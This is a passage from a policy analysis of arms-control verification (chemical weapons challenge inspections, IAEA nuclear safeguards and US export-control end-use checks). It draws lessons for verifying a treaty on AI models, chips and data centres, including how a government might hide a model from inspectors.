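The accuser may send an observer, who can follow the inspection and stay in touch with the accuser's embassy. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. The report must also describe how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider charging the accuser some of the cost.

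### How managed access protects secrets

A challenge inspection can extend to a weapons laboratory or an intelligence building that has nothing to do with chemicals. Managed access lets the host protect such places. Before inspectors enter, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a particular room.

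The host can also limit what the inspectors learn from a sample. A full analysis of soil from a rocket-fuel plant might reveal the fuel's composition, so the host may insist that the inspectors test only whether the soil contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products. The instrument can then display only that result. An information barrier, a device that shows inspectors only an agreed answer, works on the same principle.

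Where a site has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask the inspectors to choose a number or percentage of them to inspect. The method also works for rooms inside one building. Suppose the host has 20 sensitive rooms and lets the inspectors choose 5. If the host is hiding something in one room, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If it is using three rooms, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 60%. Random selection protects most of the host's secrets but works poorly against a small violation in a single place.

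A host that uses these protections must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This usually works for chemical weapons because making them takes tanks, pipes and ventilation that an inspector can recognise at a glance, even without learning what the room is for.

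### What the practice inspections show

Governments tested challenge inspections before they accepted them. In June 1992, for example, Spain submitted a report on a trial inspection to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that was negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The managed-access rules are a good guide to the secrets negotiators had in mind. They protect papers, screen contents, the appearance of machines and the composition of samples, any of which could reveal the secrets of a host that was complying with the treaty.

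The OPCW has continued to practise for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors trained in Slovakia with live chemical agents, using scenarios based on challenge inspections and alleged attacks. Instructors assessed how they surveyed a site, took samples and recorded who had handled each one. Others had set up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic, and 18 took a course in negotiation, which a team would need for the dispute over the perimeter. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists these exercises but does not report how often inspectors failed to find what was hidden in them. The exercises tested skills more than detection, so they are weak evidence that a real team would catch a determined cheat.

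The same update reports more mundane obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Only 51 had given the OPCW a permanent clearance number for chartered aircraft, which matters because inspectors cannot arrive on 12 hours' notice if their plane does not have permission to land.

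Staffing is also difficult because inspectors may normally serve for no more than seven years. The OPCW therefore keeps losing people it has trained for challenge inspections, which have never taken place. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which has helped spread knowledge and skills, according to the update. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble retaining expertise, and would also compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

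### Why nobody has asked

According to the OPCW update, no member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. There was still no sign of a first request in late November 2026, despite many accusations. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered that month, Britain accused Russia of using banned chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. It also asked the Sudanese government to finish its own investigation into reported chemical attacks in Sudan.

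Trapp and Tang think the political threshold for requesting a challenge inspection may be too high, because a request amounts to a formal accusation of cheating. Some governments describe the challenge inspection as a last resort. The OPCW had also long preferred to decide by consensus, which poorly suits a procedure that depends on speed and voting.

The accuser also risks being wrong, or being right and finding nothing. The inspectors might arrive after the host has moved the evidence, and their report would then come close to clearing the host. The possible financial charge for abusing the procedure is probably a minor worry by comparison, because a government that has spent years building a case against a rival has much more to lose from a clean report.

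Protecting intelligence sources is harder to document as a motive, but the procedure plainly puts them at risk. When a request identifies one building on a large base, the host learns that somebody knew about that building. If the information came from an employee, the host may be able to work out who it was. The word "appropriate" lets the accuser withhold some of its evidence, but the accuser must still disclose the location.

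A powerful ally could help an accused state more after an inspection than before it. Russia, for example, would need 30 other votes to stop an inspection of an ally. As Trapp notes, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance, so 14 members could block a finding that the host had broken the treaty. Russia could also veto any punishment through the UN Security Council. An accuser might reasonably doubt that it would gain much from an inspection if the Council could not agree on the result.

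Governments have also found politically easier alternatives. The United States has accused Iran of violating the Convention for decades but has never requested a challenge inspection there. By law, the US president sends Congress an annual report on other countries' compliance. According to Trapp and Tang, these reports describe US attempts to resolve concerns directly with the governments involved. The United States can therefore keep accusing Iran without putting the claim to an inspection. Iran rejects the charge. In November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told the treaty's members that Iran had never chosen to produce or use chemical weapons, in a speech published by the Iranian news site Javan Online.

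The Iranian case also shows a limit of challenge inspections. They work best when the accuser suspects a particular activity at a particular place, and many accusations aren't of that kind. In 2018 the United States formally found Iran in violation, partly for failing to declare chemical weapons that it said Iran had sent to Libya in the 1980s. Inspecting a site in Iran could do little to settle that accusation.

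In the Salisbury case, Britain likewise used none of the Article IX procedures. It invited the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, which required only a visit to Britain. It then pushed to give the OPCW a new power to identify attackers. Members approved the change in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, despite Russia's opposition.

An AI agreement could remove the need for an accuser by having certain events trigger an inspection automatically, as in some proposals. It could also let the inspectorate itself start one, which the OPCW cannot do.

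### Syria and the cost of the alternatives

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and international inspectors verified the destruction of the stockpile it declared. New reports of chemical attacks began in early 2014, along with doubts about whether the declaration was complete, but no member requested a challenge inspection. Instead, the Director-General set up two special teams through negotiations with the Syrian government, one to establish whether attacks had taken place and another to investigate gaps in the declaration.

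According to Trapp and Tang, these teams' consultations led Syria to declare another production facility and three more research sites. But the teams depended on Syrian cooperation, which dwindled. The United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Remains Incomplete* records that in May 2023 the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that every effort to arrange the next round of consultations was still failing. At the same meeting, the United States accused Russia of shielding Syria, and Russia dismissed the complaints about Syrian cooperation as groundless. By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and 26 issues remained open, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

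After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that by January 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. In May the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors had missed these weapons for more than a decade while they relied on Assad's consent.

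A challenge inspection might not have found them. An accuser would have needed to know which of more than 100 sites to name, and each request covers one site for 84 hours. The war would have made many visits dangerous. Even with a cooperative government, the OPCW had to postpone a visit to one military base in 2025 because nobody could guarantee the team's safety, and inspectors arrived only in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

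In at least one case, the accusing states could name specific sites. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies waited a week and then bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The timetable would in principle have allowed it, since the longest delay between notice and access is five days. The inspectors might have found nothing or been obstructed, but an inspection would have tested the intelligence before anyone acted on it.

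The search in Syria is now short of money. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, mainly because of unpaid American contributions, and its new head said it would pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria. One outside expert warned that it would also be unable to start new investigations, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). An AI inspectorate would face the same risk if the one or two countries with the most AI to inspect provided most of its money.

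### Can an unused right still deter?

The right to request a challenge inspection can be useful even if no member exercises it. A government planning a secret chemical plant has to consider that inspectors could be at the gate within a day or two of a request. It may build a smaller plant, spend more on concealment or give up the idea. The threat of an inspection could also make a suspected state more willing to answer questions privately, and members do use the treaty's provisions for bilateral clarification.

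This argument is hard to test, because nobody can count the plants that governments decided not to build. Syria shows only that the right did not deter one government, which was fighting for survival. Still, the right can deter a government only if it believes somebody would request an inspection. American officials and outside analysts were already warning in the treaty's early years that the procedure would lose credibility if nobody used it soon. After almost three decades without a request, a government planning to cheat has good reason to discount the threat, though probably not to ignore it.

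An AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice inspections routine. If each side had to carry out several a year, a request would no longer be an accusation, and inspectors would gain experience. The inspections would also reveal gaps, such as missing flight clearances, before a crisis. But both sides would have to open sensitive sites regularly, even when nobody suspected a violation.

### Five days' warning for a file

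Suppose a government suspects that drones at a rival's air base carry a general model as well as the declared narrow one, and requests a challenge inspection under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The base commander learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The model's owner could save a copy to a portable drive within minutes and start deleting the other copies before the inspectors leave for the base.

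The exit checks would not help much. An officer could walk past the inspectors with the drive in her pocket, because the rules exempt people from searches. She could also send the file over a network, which a vehicle log would not record. The rules suit chemical weapons because nobody carries out a militarily useful quantity of nerve agent on their person.

Deletion alone may leave the model recoverable. Many systems remove only the entry that tells the computer where a file is, and the data stay on the drive until something overwrites them. But 12 hours is plenty of time for overwriting. At 100 megabytes a second, a single drive could overwrite 4.3 terabytes:

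100 megabytes × 43,200 seconds = 4,320,000 megabytes

That is many times the storage a small drone is likely to need.

A chemical plant is harder to clean because production can leave residue in drains, soil and porous surfaces, and the treaty lets inspectors test for breakdown products as well as the agent itself. Munitions also take time to move. Some of Assad's munitions were still at undeclared sites more than a year after he lost power.

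An AI model would leave traces too, though mostly outside the drone. A server that distributed it might have a record of the transfer, and backups might contain a copy. Some drives count the total data written to them, so a sudden jump after the notice would be suspicious. Drones away from the base might still carry the model if the owner could not update them in time. Engineers would remember working on it, and there might be manuals, test results or invoices.

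Chemical inspectors already look for evidence of this sort. In its reports on Syria, the OPCW has asked the authorities to preserve suspected sites and hand over copies of documents and archives, along with information on any electronic devices found there (OPCW, 2026). But the new Syrian government wants to expose its predecessor's programme, while a government hiding its own model would have a reason to edit the logs. It could do so, although it could not alter chemical traces in soil. Missing records would justify more questions but would not prove that a model had been there.

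An AI agreement could prohibit any change to the software once the host receives notice of an inspection, which would make deleting evidence riskier. Inspectors would then look for signs of a change, which may be easier to find than a deleted model. Each drone would need a log of software changes that its owner could not rewrite, and the parties would have to install the logging system long before anyone made an accusation.

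Managed access would be a problem even if the model were still there. The chemical rules expressly allow the host to log off computers and cover electronic equipment. These measures usually do little to hinder a search for nerve agent, but in a search for a model they could hide the only thing the inspectors came to find. The host would still have to show by other means that the computer held no model, and the usual means would fail. An inspector can rule out a chemical reactor by looking into a room from the doorway, but looking at a drive doesn't show whether it holds a model.

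The rule would therefore need rewriting so that the host could still cover maps, mission plans and the screens that display them, but would have to leave the storage and memory open to some agreed test. Random selection would carry over well, since inspectors could choose drones by serial number and the host would have to present those particular aircraft. Restricting the test to an agreed question would also carry over, provided that the inspectors could trust the equipment used to answer it.

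The chemical treaty's inspection timetable is better suited to things that cannot disappear in five days. The owner of a large data centre could erase every drive before inspectors arrived, but the building, chips and power lines would still be there. Challenge inspections could therefore help check for undeclared computing sites, which are more like the hidden factories the negotiators had in mind.

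## The treaty record: nuclear safeguards and dual-use equipment

Nobody can copy plutonium or quickly erase it, so inspectors can keep accounts of it much as a bank keeps accounts of money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, built its safeguards on such accounts. The IAEA says it applied them in 190 states in 2024 and made more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Nuclear equipment, which is the closer parallel to the computers that run AI models, has been harder to track because ordinary factories use many of the same machines and metals.

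### Accounts that should balance

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make any. Each must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The operator of a plant records what comes in and what goes out, and measures everything on the premises from time to time. Inspectors then check whether the books and the stock agree:

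opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If it has only 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck inside the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken them.

The operator could falsify the books, so inspectors measure some of the material themselves. This is easiest where the material comes in separate items, such as reactor fuel assemblies. Powders, liquids and gases have to be measured with instruments, which are never exact. If a plant processed 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 8 kilograms even if no one had cheated.

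Eight kilograms is also the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The significant quantity of uranium depends on its share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. This share is about 0.7% in natural uranium, and enrichment raises it. The agency calls uranium highly enriched if the share is 20% or more.

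The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The quantities and times in this table come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
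| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency's figures quantify the two vague parts of Nitze's standard, how large a violation matters and how soon someone must detect it. The figures are not entirely consistent, because a state that started from metal could finish its bomb parts in ten days, well inside the one-month detection goal. But the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency can accept longer detection goals in a state where it has found no sign of secret work.

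Seals and cameras preserve what inspectors have already established between visits. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, gives the examples of cameras in stores of used fuel and seals on reactor components. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. The 2001 glossary treats these devices as complements to accounting and lists tricks they have to guard against, such as replacing missing fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

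These safeguards depend on the nature of the material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Obtaining enough of either is also the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors who track the material are therefore monitoring the step that a violator would find hardest to avoid.

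### What Iraq hid behind correct accounts

In the 1980s, inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. They checked the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors and found it where Iraq said it was. In other buildings on the same site, and at secret plants elsewhere, Iraq was working on undeclared ways to enrich uranium. Iraq had declared no nuclear material in those buildings, so the inspectors did not enter them.

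Iraq's largest enrichment effort relied on calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and later abandoned the method as inefficient, so few people expected to find it in Iraq. Iraq also bought machine tools and materials from foreign companies, often with a plausible civilian explanation.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a base at Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, another team found papers on the weapons programme in Baghdad. The team refused to hand over the papers, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

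Iraq had also planned to use material it had declared to inspectors. In 1995 it admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had started a crash programme to extract the enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build a single bomb. Inspectors came about twice a year, so Iraq might have had months before anyone noticed. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the attempt.

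Iraq was the most serious such failure but not the only one. Baker finds that safeguards centred on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although others discovered the programmes, or the governments abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

The agreements already obliged the IAEA to see that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, and in 1993 it began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, such as wiping surfaces during inspections and testing the dust for traces of uranium. Other measures required new consent from each state, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. More than 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

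A state with an Additional Protocol has to describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research (including research that involves no uranium) and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. Under these rules, they could have gained access to the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Away from nuclear sites, inspectors usually need a question to resolve before they can ask for access, and the host can protect its secrets through managed access.

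### Who may look at the equipment

Governments have three quite different arrangements for nuclear equipment, and the IAEA's own powers vary greatly between them.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state declares the factories that make certain equipment for nuclear use, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. Every three months it reports its exports of specified nuclear equipment, with the quantity, date and destination. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery and follow up if the accounts differ. To resolve a discrepancy, inspectors can visit the factory or the equipment's destination, take samples, and read production and shipping records. They do not keep a running balance of every rotor the way they do for uranium.

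Many useful goods are not on those lists because they have mainly civilian uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 48 exporting governments, agreed on a separate list of such dual-use goods in 1992, largely because of what Iraq had bought. The list covers certain machine tools, carbon fibres, vacuum pumps and metals, and defines them by performance. For example, it includes high-strength aluminium in tubes or cylinders more than 75 millimetres across. Each government decides whether to license a sale and whether to visit the buyer. The IAEA publishes the list but does not run it, and inspectors have no right to see an item just because it is listed.

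The Security Council created special arrangements for two countries, one of which was Iraq. From 1991, inspectors there could go anywhere, tag machine tools and install cameras in ordinary factories. An export-import mechanism added in 1996 required both the supplier and Iraq to notify the inspectors of any sale of listed dual-use goods. The inspectors could examine the goods on arrival and again in the factory that used them. No other arrangement let international inspectors follow dual-use equipment so closely, and Iraq accepted this one only after losing a war. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for four years.

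Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers required anyone selling it listed goods to use a procurement channel. A working group of the deal's parties reviewed each sale, and the Security Council had to approve it. The IAEA could visit the places where Iran used equipment designed for nuclear purposes, while the exporting state had the right to check dual-use goods. The channel ended when the Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force in September 2025.

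An AI chip is more like the goods on the suppliers' list than like a centrifuge rotor. If an agreement on AI followed the usual nuclear practice, the exporting government would decide who could buy chips, and international inspectors would have no right to see them afterwards. The Iraqi arrangement would be far more useful for verification, but a major power would be very unlikely to agree to it voluntarily.

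### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and the authorities seized one shipment in Jordan. The tubes were 81 millimetres across, just over the suppliers' limit. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, and the American government made them a central part of its case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, which some centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought was more likely.

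When inspectors returned in November 2002, they began with the tubes' specifications. The tubes were 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. A centrifuge rotor needs much thinner walls because it must spin extremely fast, so Iraq would have had to machine away most of the metal. Before 1991, its engineers had worked on wider rotors made of carbon fibre or a special steel, and going back to narrow aluminium ones would have been odd.

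Iraq had asked for more precise dimensions than a cheap rocket seemed to need, which still suggested centrifuges. The inspectors therefore examined design papers, purchase records and the minutes of the committees that had set the requirements, and interviewed the engineers. The papers showed how Iraq had tightened the tolerances over time as it tried to improve the rocket.

The tubes also matched a weapon Iraq already had, an 81-millimetre rocket copied from an Italian design. In the 1990s, inspectors had seen tens of thousands of tubes with the same dimensions at a factory that made these rockets. Their records were probably the strongest evidence because they dated from years before anyone argued about the tubes and Iraq could not have altered them, whereas it could have forged committee minutes in 2002.

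On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. He had already told the Council in January that trying to buy the tubes broke the UN's restrictions on Iraq, whatever they were for. The inspectors had taken about 100 days, and the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's March statement. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, also concluded in 2004 that rockets best explained the purchase.

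Inspectors could examine a suspicious drone computer in the same way. Suppose the declared model for recognising vehicles needs 100 megabytes of memory and the computer has 32 gigabytes. The surplus might mean that the owner intends to run a general model, or only that the supplier sells one size of board. Purchase orders, design papers and older drones from the same factory could help show which explanation is right. The older drones would be the most convincing comparison if inspectors had recorded the drones' specifications before any dispute.

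But evidence of why someone bought a computer would go out of date sooner than evidence of why Iraq bought rocket tubes. Iraq would have needed months of skilled work to turn a rocket tube into a rotor, so its reason for buying the tubes was a fair guide to what it could do with them. Someone who bought an oversized computer for an innocent reason could copy a general model onto it within hours.

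### Iran and the loss of the accounts

Recent events in Iran show what happens to nuclear accounts when inspectors lose access. Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and took the rest from operating records. At a full 60%, this amounts to more than ten significant quantities:

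440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg = 10.6

Iran would still have to enrich the uranium further for a typical weapon. According to the same report, the agency reminded Iran on 30 July 2025 of the agency's one-month goal for checking such material and said a check was overdue. By mid-November 2026, the agency had not checked the material for 17 months.

Inspectors' access had been shrinking for years before the bombing. Iran had applied its Additional Protocol voluntarily, without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other devices the IAEA had installed under the 2015 deal. On 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli attack, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over material and activities at undeclared sites. The agency's Director General had told the board that three of these sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme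 that lasted until the early 2000s. Because of uranium traces, questions about the sites were still open about two decades after the work ended.

After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation, then allowed some visits to undamaged sites in the autumn. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections again. In early June, inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists 22 declared facilities and says that, except for those at Bushehr, the agency had received no information about them and had no access to them in that period. One of these facilities was a new enrichment plant that Iran had announced the day before the first attack, and the agency did not know exactly where it was.

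Satellite images gave the agency only a little more information. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. It has said it believes more than 200 kilograms of the uranium remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

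On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president said later that month that his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but saw no other facility. In a mid-November report, the agency urged Iran to let inspectors return in "incremental steps" and said it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

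If inspectors return to Iran, they can compare the uranium they find with their estimate of what Iran had on 13 June 2025, although bomb damage will make this difficult. They have no such baseline for centrifuges, because Iran could have made any number of them since it removed the cameras. Although the gap in monitoring is only a few years long, the IAEA (2025) has stated that it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has produced.

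### Chips can be counted, copies cannot

Governments could account for AI chips somewhat as they do for uranium. The specialised chips in data centres come from a small number of factories, and an inspector can give each one an identity. Suppose a company starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500 in front of inspectors. It should have 11,500. If it can show only 11,350, 150 are missing. Measurement error can't explain the shortfall, as it might at a plutonium plant, because chips are counted rather than weighed.

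It is less clear whether 150 missing chips matter. Suppose that training a banned model takes 1,000 chips running for 100 days, or 100,000 chip-days. With 150 chips, the same work would take nearly two years:

100,000 chip-days ÷ 150 chips = 667 days

A significant quantity of chips would therefore have to be defined for a specific period of time and revised regularly. If better methods halved the computing required, the 150 chips would finish in under a year. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes much more slowly, because it depends mostly on physics.

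Chips also emit no radiation, so inspectors can't use detectors to find undeclared ones. An owner could move chips from one data centre to another ahead of the inspectors, as a nuclear operator might borrow fuel, unless inspectors recorded serial numbers or visited both sites at once. As the count of centrifuges in Iran suggests, an inspectorate that started counting after companies had sold millions of chips could not check its starting total.

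Baker thinks these difficulties are manageable. He considers rules on large-scale training, with verification mechanisms built into advanced chips, and estimates that inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. To prepare, engineers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early and expand it later, as they did with nuclear safeguards.

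In 2023 he also expected that concerns about revealing data centre locations would be manageable, since nearly all states had disclosed their nuclear energy facilities. Declared facilities in Iran have since been bombed, and in February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its essential security. The attackers probably already knew most of the locations, but a government deciding whether to list its data centres may still see the list as a set of targets.

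Inspectors would learn little about a drone that carries one small computer by accounting for chips, so they would have to account for the model's weights. Material accounting can detect the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the store then holds 8 kilograms less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector would find the one declared file at the start and end of the year even if a thousand copies existed elsewhere.

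The other safeguards figures don't work for software for the same reason. A significant quantity of a banned model is a single copy, and installing it takes minutes. Even daily inspections would be too infrequent to meet a detection goal based on that time. A seal on a drone's computer could still show whether anyone had opened the machine since the last visit, but it would not stop an update by radio.

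### Judging a whole state

Since the 1990s the IAEA has relied less on nuclear material accounts alone. It now considers together everything it knows about a state's nuclear activities, an approach it calls the state-level concept. Analysts work out the plausible routes by which the state could acquire one significant quantity. A route might start with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret plutonium extraction at a declared plant, and end with plutonium metal production at a hidden workshop. The analysts then choose inspections that could expose each step. They assess what is technically possible without guessing at the government's intentions.

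The agency may eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a state with an Additional Protocol remains in peaceful use. It first drew this "broader conclusion" in 1999. The agency bases this conclusion on finding no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or work. Some governments, including Russia, were uneasy with the approach because they thought it gave the agency's staff too much discretion. The agency replied that it used a fixed list of objective factors, such as a state's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation, and that it claimed no new legal powers.

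The method looks attractive for AI because inspectors don't have to count the banned item itself. But finding no sign of a violation is reassuring only if a violation would probably leave one. Suppose analysts start with a 10% suspicion that a state is cheating, and that cheating would produce a visible sign nine times out of ten. If they see nothing, and ignoring false alarms, their suspicion should fall to about 1%:

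(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011

If cheating produced a sign only two times out of ten, seeing nothing would hardly change their minds:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.082

Secretly training a leading AI model is probably closer to the first case, because the chips, electricity and staff it needs could all attract attention. Analysts could map the possible routes to such a model and look for evidence at each step. Under current IAEA rules, a state should submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and governments could require similar early notice for large data centres.

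Putting a general model into a drone is closer to the second case. Almost any government could download and install one, so mapping the routes would not help inspectors choose where to look. Inspectors would learn more from features the government could not easily change, such as how much memory its drones have, or from activities it had to repeat, such as training crews to give the drones orders that no vehicle-recognition model could follow.

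## The administrative record: export-control end-use checks

A government that controls an export can attach conditions to the sale and later send an official to see whether the buyer is keeping them. These visits, called end-use checks, require no treaty, because the government can block sales to any buyer who refuses one. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, is responsible for checks on these goods, which range from machine tools to AI chips.

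### From licence to blacklist

An exporter of a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, naming the buyer, the final user and the intended use. The final user may also have to sign an end-user statement promising how it will use the item and who will have it. For many exports to China, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issues this statement, under a requirement that the Bureau's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) updated.

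If the Bureau has doubts about the buyer, it can order a pre-licence check, in which an official visits the buyer before the goods leave. The visit helps establish that the company exists and has a plausible need for the goods. After delivery, the Bureau can order a post-shipment verification to see whether the goods arrived and whether the user is keeping its promise.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how a check proceeds. Analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, including some that needed no licence. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, visits the company. The officer then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the user is complying. "Unfavourable"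 means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or was not at its address.

An unfavourable rating should start an investigation and put the company on an internal watch list, which flags its later licence applications. A company with an unverified rating also goes on the watch list, and the Bureau may add it to the public Unverified List. Exporters must then get a signed statement from the company even for goods that need no licence. The Entity List is harsher because exporters need a licence to sell the company many goods that would otherwise need none, but it is not a complete ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 criticises the Biden administration for granting more than 2,100 licences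 for sales to listed companies.

### How many checks, and what they find

According to the same annual report, the Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025. Only 54 took place before the Bureau decided on a licence, and 1,786 after shipment. The total has risen from more than 1,100 in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and more than 1,440 in 2024, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

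The annual report does not break these checks down by result. Bureau officials said in 2024 that about a quarter of checks usually ended as unfavourable or unverified. The May audit gives exact figures for 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 13.9% |

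End-use checks were inconclusive more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. These shares do not measure how much trade is illegal, because analysts pick suspicious shipments to check. The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons exports, Blue Lantern. Slightly under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Figures for dual-use goods may improve because a 2025 law requires the Bureau to report to Congress on its checks every year (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

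Very few people do this work. The Bureau had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). Officers carried out about 88% of that year's checks, so if their number stayed at 12, each made about 135:

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 = 135

That is more than two visits a week, on top of travel and reports. Teams of two agents fly in from the United States to cover some of the other countries and may make 25 to 30 visits in a week. At that pace, a visit can hardly involve more than looking at the goods and asking a few questions.

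By July 2026 the Bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He was asking for money, but the numbers support his claim. How many officers would be enough is less clear. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2025 that the Bureau had no long-term plan for assessing its staffing needs.

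### Where the checks went wrong

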